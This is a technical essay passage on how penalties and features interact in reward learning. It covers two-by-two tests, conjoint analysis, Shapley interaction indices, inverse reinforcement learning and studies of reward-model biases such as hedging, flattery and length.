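*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still adds the scores for each criterion but transforms them first, because criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects. If a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the total.

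Another option is to rescale each reward to the same spread within the group. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) does this to stop an easy formatting reward from outweighing the accuracy reward, and reports more stable training. Verma tried a similar method on the search agent and found that it weakened the signal for correctness, because avoiding repeated searches then counted as much as being right.

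The best choice may depend on what the extra rewards measure. Brevity is of little use in a wrong answer, so almost nothing is lost when a gate withholds the reward for it. Covering the evidence can be a step towards the right answer, but a gate would withhold that reward from a model that used most of the evidence well and still drew the wrong conclusion.

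## Testing for interactions and learning them from data

Before training an agent on a penalty, a designer can test whether it needs a gate or should become a bonus in some contexts. The test requires data in which the penalised element varies within each context. Comparing cases in one context can't show what the element does in another, which was Kagan's objection to contrast arguments.

### Varying the element and its context separately

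Suppose we don't know what a mountaineer values. We offer 100 choices between a dangerous and a safe version of a climb, and 100 choices between a dangerous and a safe afternoon off the mountain. The (invented) results are:

| Context | Chose danger | Chose safety | Log odds of choosing danger | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb** | 80 | 20 | 1.386 | 0.90 to 1.88 |
| **No climb** | 30 | 70 | −0.847 | −1.28 to −0.42 |

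The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second. They are convenient because most methods that learn rewards from choices use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as before. Under this model, the log odds equal the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B).

The interaction is 1.386 − (−0.847) = 2.23. Its standard error is the square root of 1/80 + 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/70, or 0.33, which gives an interval from 1.58 to 2.88. This interval excludes zero, which shows that the effect of danger depends on the climb, but not that the effect changes sign. To show a sign change, the intervals for the two rows must lie on opposite sides of zero, as they do here.

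If we had pooled the 200 choices, we would have found that the mountaineer chose danger 55% of the time, with an interval from 48% to 62%, which is consistent with indifference to danger.

Interactions take more data to measure than average effects. With n ratings in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n for the average effect of danger and 2s/√n for the interaction, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many ratings.

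The experimenter also has to control the context. If we only compared people who chose to climb with people who chose to stay home, any difference might come from the people rather than the context. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating context variables as if the experimenter had randomised them along with everything else.

### Conjoint analysis

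Conjoint experiments apply the same idea to many attributes at once. Participants choose between profiles, such as two holidays, whose attributes a computer sets at random. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) traces this measure to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues.

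That average depends on which profiles the experimenter shows. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) writes an element's main effect as a weighted average of its effects in each context. With the values from the original climb table, danger has an effect of −4 without a climb and +5 with one. If a share p of the profiles are climbs, its average effect is

(1 − p)(−4) + p(5) = 9p − 4.

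| Share of profiles that are climbs | Average effect of danger |
|---|---|
| 0% | −4 |
| 25% | −1.75 |
| 44.4% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.5 |
| 100% | +5 |

The same person appears to hate danger, not care about it, or love it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out more generally that an average effect near zero doesn't show that a factor has little influence.

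One remedy is to calculate the effect separately for profiles that share a given attribute, such as all the climbs. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes this conditional effect as the usual way to test for interactions. Another is to fit a model with a term for every pair of attributes, as *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) does. The score of a profile is then

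constant + one term per attribute + one term per pair of attributes,

and a logistic function turns the score into a probability.

Ten attributes with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 free interaction terms, for a total of 720. If none of these interactions were real, testing each term at the 5% level would still produce about 36 false positives. A designer who is worried about one penalty can avoid most of them by testing only the nine pairs that include the penalised attribute, and choosing those pairs before looking at the data.

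Converting scores to probabilities can also create interactions. If two attributes each add 2 to a score that starts at 0, the first raises the probability by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it by 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the score is a plain sum. Like any increasing rescaling, this conversion can't produce a sign reversal.

### Shapley values and interaction indices

With many elements, there are too many contexts to list, so researchers summarise them with an index. The Shapley value comes from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings among its members. If v(S) is the value when only the elements in S are present, the Shapley value of element i among d elements is

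the sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of elements in S. The weights average the change in value from adding i over all the orders in which the elements can be added. For the climb, danger gets ½(−4) + ½(5) = 0.5 and climbing gets ½(3) + ½(12) = 7.5. The two add up to 8, the value of the dangerous climb, but the 0.5 doesn't show that danger lowers the value by 4 on its own and raises it by 5 when added to climbing.

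The Shapley interaction index does the same for pairs. In the form that *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives, the index for elements i and j is

the sum over all sets T without i and j of [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × [v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)].

For the climb, T can only be empty, so the index equals the interaction, 9. It isn't meant to be added to the Shapley values, since 0.5 + 7.5 + 9 = 17, more than twice what the dangerous climb is worth. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes an index whose terms add up to the total. For the climb, the terms are −4 for danger, 3 for climbing and 9 for the pair. These are also the coefficients in 3x − 4y + 9xy, so a designer writing down a reward may find them more useful.

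An interaction index is still an average, so it can hide an interaction that changes sign. Suppose the mountaineer sometimes brings a child, and danger then lowers the reward by 4 off the mountain and by 13 on it. The interaction between danger and climbing is −9 with the child and 9 without. The Shapley interaction index weights each by ½, so it equals 0.

Calculating these indices exactly requires the value of every combination, which for 20 elements means about a million. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) estimates them from a sample of combinations instead.

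Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use Shapley values differently, with v(S) measuring how accurately someone could predict a rating from the elements in S. This version can detect an element that matters even if its average effect is close to zero. If the four cases in the climb table are equally common, their values have a variance of 19.19. Knowing whether there is danger explains 0.06 of that 19.19 by itself, but 5.13 for someone who already knows whether there is a climb. The average of the two is 2.59, or 14% of the total variance. The 14% shows that danger matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the value.

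### What an additive learner makes of the climb

Suppose a program learns a reward as a sum, using equal numbers of examples from the four cells of the climb table. The least-squares fit starts at −2.25, adds 7.5 for a climb and adds 0.5 for danger:

| Case | True value | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| **Danger alone** | −4 | −1.75 | +2.25 |
| **Safe climb** | 3 | 5.25 | +2.25 |
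| **Dangerous climb** | 8 | 5.75 | −2.25 |

Each of the fit's errors is a quarter the size of the interaction. An agent trained on the fit would correctly choose the dangerous climb when the mountain is open. When the mountain is closed, the agent would seek out pointless danger, because danger alone scores −1.75 and doing nothing scores −2.25.

A learner trained only on climbs makes a larger mistake. From values of 3 and 8, it estimates that danger is worth +5 and applies that estimate everywhere. Its predictions for climbs are perfect, so testing it on more climbs won't reveal the problem.

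Adding the product xy to the model isn't enough to fix this. During a climb, x is always 1, so xy equals y and the two features are indistinguishable. The correct weights of −4 on danger and 9 on the product fit the data exactly, but so do 5 and 0, or any other pair that adds up to 5. A single example from off the mountain would do more to separate the two weights than a thousand more climbs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies this kind of gap in robot learning. It builds on a method that uses patterns in the teaching data to detect which features a person's examples leave undetermined, and it works out what the robot should then ask.

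### Learning rewards from choices and behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends this assumption by citing Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that linear rewards are needed to keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because the features themselves can capture any non-linearity. The product xy is an example of a non-linear feature.

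In this framework, people compare behaviours, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The mountaineer prefers a dangerous climb to a safe one but a quiet afternoon to a dangerous one, which together rule out every fixed weight on danger. Either the mountaineer made a mistake or a feature is missing. If the interaction term xy is included, the answers are consistent as long as the weight on danger is negative and the weights on danger and xy have a positive sum.

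These two comparisons show the direction of the effect in each context, but not its size. Someone who always takes the dangerous climb might value the danger at 0.1 or at 50. Noisy choices, like the 80 to 20 split above, show the size, but only relative to the noise. Neither kind of choice determines the reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to every option's reward doesn't change any comparison.

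Observed behaviour also may not reveal which options a person rejected. A mountaineer who avoids danger off the mountain will be seen in danger only while climbing. A learner can infer a dislike of danger from the mountaineer's afternoons at home only if it knows that a dangerous alternative was available.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask people about context directly. In their kitchen example, a robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. From the answers, the robot learns an adjusted version of the feature that barely changes with distance when the stove is cold. It then learns a reward from the adjusted features using ordinary preference questions.

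In tests with simulated users, this approach needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned the effects of context indirectly, and was up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 questions. The overall saving is smaller, because in the tests with one context-dependent feature, each method had already used 100 questions to learn its features. The approach also assumes that context changes how much a feature matters while the person's underlying preference stays the same, which fits the stove example. For the mountaineer, the question "in which situation does the robot better respect danger?" has no clear meaning, and asking which of two levels of danger is preferable in each context would work better.

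### Editing one feature of a response

Reward models used to train language models are large neural networks that score a response to a prompt. They can represent almost any interaction, but nobody can identify those interactions by inspecting the weights, so researchers change one feature of a response and score it again.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model first rewrites a response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to take it out again. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing the first rewrite with the original, because both now contain the accidental changes that rewriting introduces. Three people also judged each pair. The results give two measures:

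- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of the human judges.

The models preferred the altered version in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in 39.4%.

Skew is an average over prompts, so it can hide a sign reversal completely. Suppose half the prompts ask for instructions, where people prefer lists, and half ask for a letter of condolence, where they prefer prose. A model with the opposite preferences has the same skew as the people, 50%, but its miscalibration is 100%. Breaking the skew down by type of prompt would show the reversal.

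Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models didn't favour these features more than people did. Training a model on examples in which a feature always loses is much like adding a fixed penalty, and it works best for features that people rarely want.

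The same problem occurs with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing a bias towards long answers more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a two-by-two test on right and wrong answers, each with and without a phrase expressing uncertainty. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The effect of hedging should therefore change sign, lowering the score of a right answer and raising the score of a wrong one.

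All five reward models tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. They behaved as if hedging carried a fixed penalty.

Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on questions it could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. This suggests that the models had already learned something like the right interaction, but a general penalty on hedging outweighed it. For example, if hedging should change the reward by −1 for a right answer and +1 for a wrong one, a constant penalty of 3 turns these into −4 and −2, so the model prefers direct answers in both cases until the constant is removed.

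Averaging over reward models can also mislead. When Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 to 477 words, an older reward model scored the longer versions higher, while several newer ones scored them lower.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest which behaviours a reward model rewards. They check each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one test, adding the behaviour raised the score 65% of the time and removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, but both worked for only 48% of the suggestions. Across all the reward models and explainers they tried, this share was between 38% and 48%. Some of the failures may come from interactions, since the two responses provide different contexts for the behaviour.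 Others may come from poor rewrites or wrong suggestions. Repeating each edit in several responses of the same kind would help to tell these causes apart.

The same edits can serve as training data, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). To teach a reversal, the designer would need edited pairs from both contexts, labeled so that the version preferred in one context is rejected in the other.

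### When the wrong model predicts better

An additive model of non-additive preferences has an error that more data can't remove. A model with interactions has more numbers to estimate, and with few data the estimates are noisy. For a two-by-two table with n ratings per cell, a standard deviation of s and an interaction I, the average squared errors are

additive model: I²/16 + 3s²/(4n)

full model: s²/n.

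The additive model therefore predicts better when n is below 4s²/I². If the ratings have a standard deviation of 9, the mountaineer's interaction of 9 is worth including once there are about four ratings per cell. An interaction of 1 isn't worth including until there are 324 ratings per cell.

Several studies find that models without interactions predict almost as well as models with them. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, predicted overall ratings of 2,000 answers from the scores of ten specialised judges. A linear model explained 54.4% of the variance, a sum of one curve per judge explained 57.5%, and a neural network that could also learn interactions explained 57.8%. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, so this is weak evidence about people.

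Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, predicted real human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including short stories, jokes, software and academic papers, from criteria that a language model can check. Allowing the criteria to interact made no difference to accuracy on new texts. A model trained on the full text was often much better. Fitting separate criteria-based models to subfields did not close this gap, although taboo subjects, for instance, might help dark comedy and hurt slapstick. The main problem was therefore missing elements rather than missing interactions.

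Richer models can do worse. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that reward models often fit people's pooled preferences best with an intermediate level of detail. They point out that a group's choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that more detail exposes more of these cycles. No reward can fit a cycle, with or without interactions. But a reward model can ignore extra detail, so cycles alone can't make the best possible fit worse. Limited data or imperfect training must also contribute.

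The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Kitch and Shah, who analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and also give an overall rating. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 if the other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 if they were 3 or 4. Of the models they tried, the fully linear one made the worst predictions on new reviews.

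Their method can fit any pattern in which a higher score never lowers the rating, but it adds a penalty for departing from a linear model. It sets the size of that penalty by choosing the value that predicts best on held-out data, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the simple and the flexible model in advance. In simulations where the overall value depended on the weaker of two criteria, the linear model's error was 1.2 times their method's error with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. When the true preferences were linear, the two methods did about equally well at every sample size.

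How much a flexible model helps depends on the purpose. On hotel reviews, their method lowered prediction error by only 8% to 12%, because most of the error was noise, but it cut the part that a better model could remove by 54% to 69%. A flexible model also needs many more ratings as criteria are added. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on its error shrinks with the number of ratings N as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of criteria. With six criteria, halving the bound takes 64 times as many ratings, while a linear model's error halves with twice as many if preferences really are linear.

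These studies don't settle whether an additive model is adequate for penalties. Kitch and Shah assume that signs never reverse, which is reasonable for soundness or cleanliness but not for danger or hedging. All the studies also measure accuracy on typical cases, whereas an agent looks for the action with the highest reward. If 99% of the test cases are climbs, a reward that is wrong about danger off the mountain will still look very accurate, and the agent will act on the mistake every time the mountain is closed. It therefore makes sense to use an additive model for most elements and save some questions for a two-by-two test of each element that will carry a large penalty.
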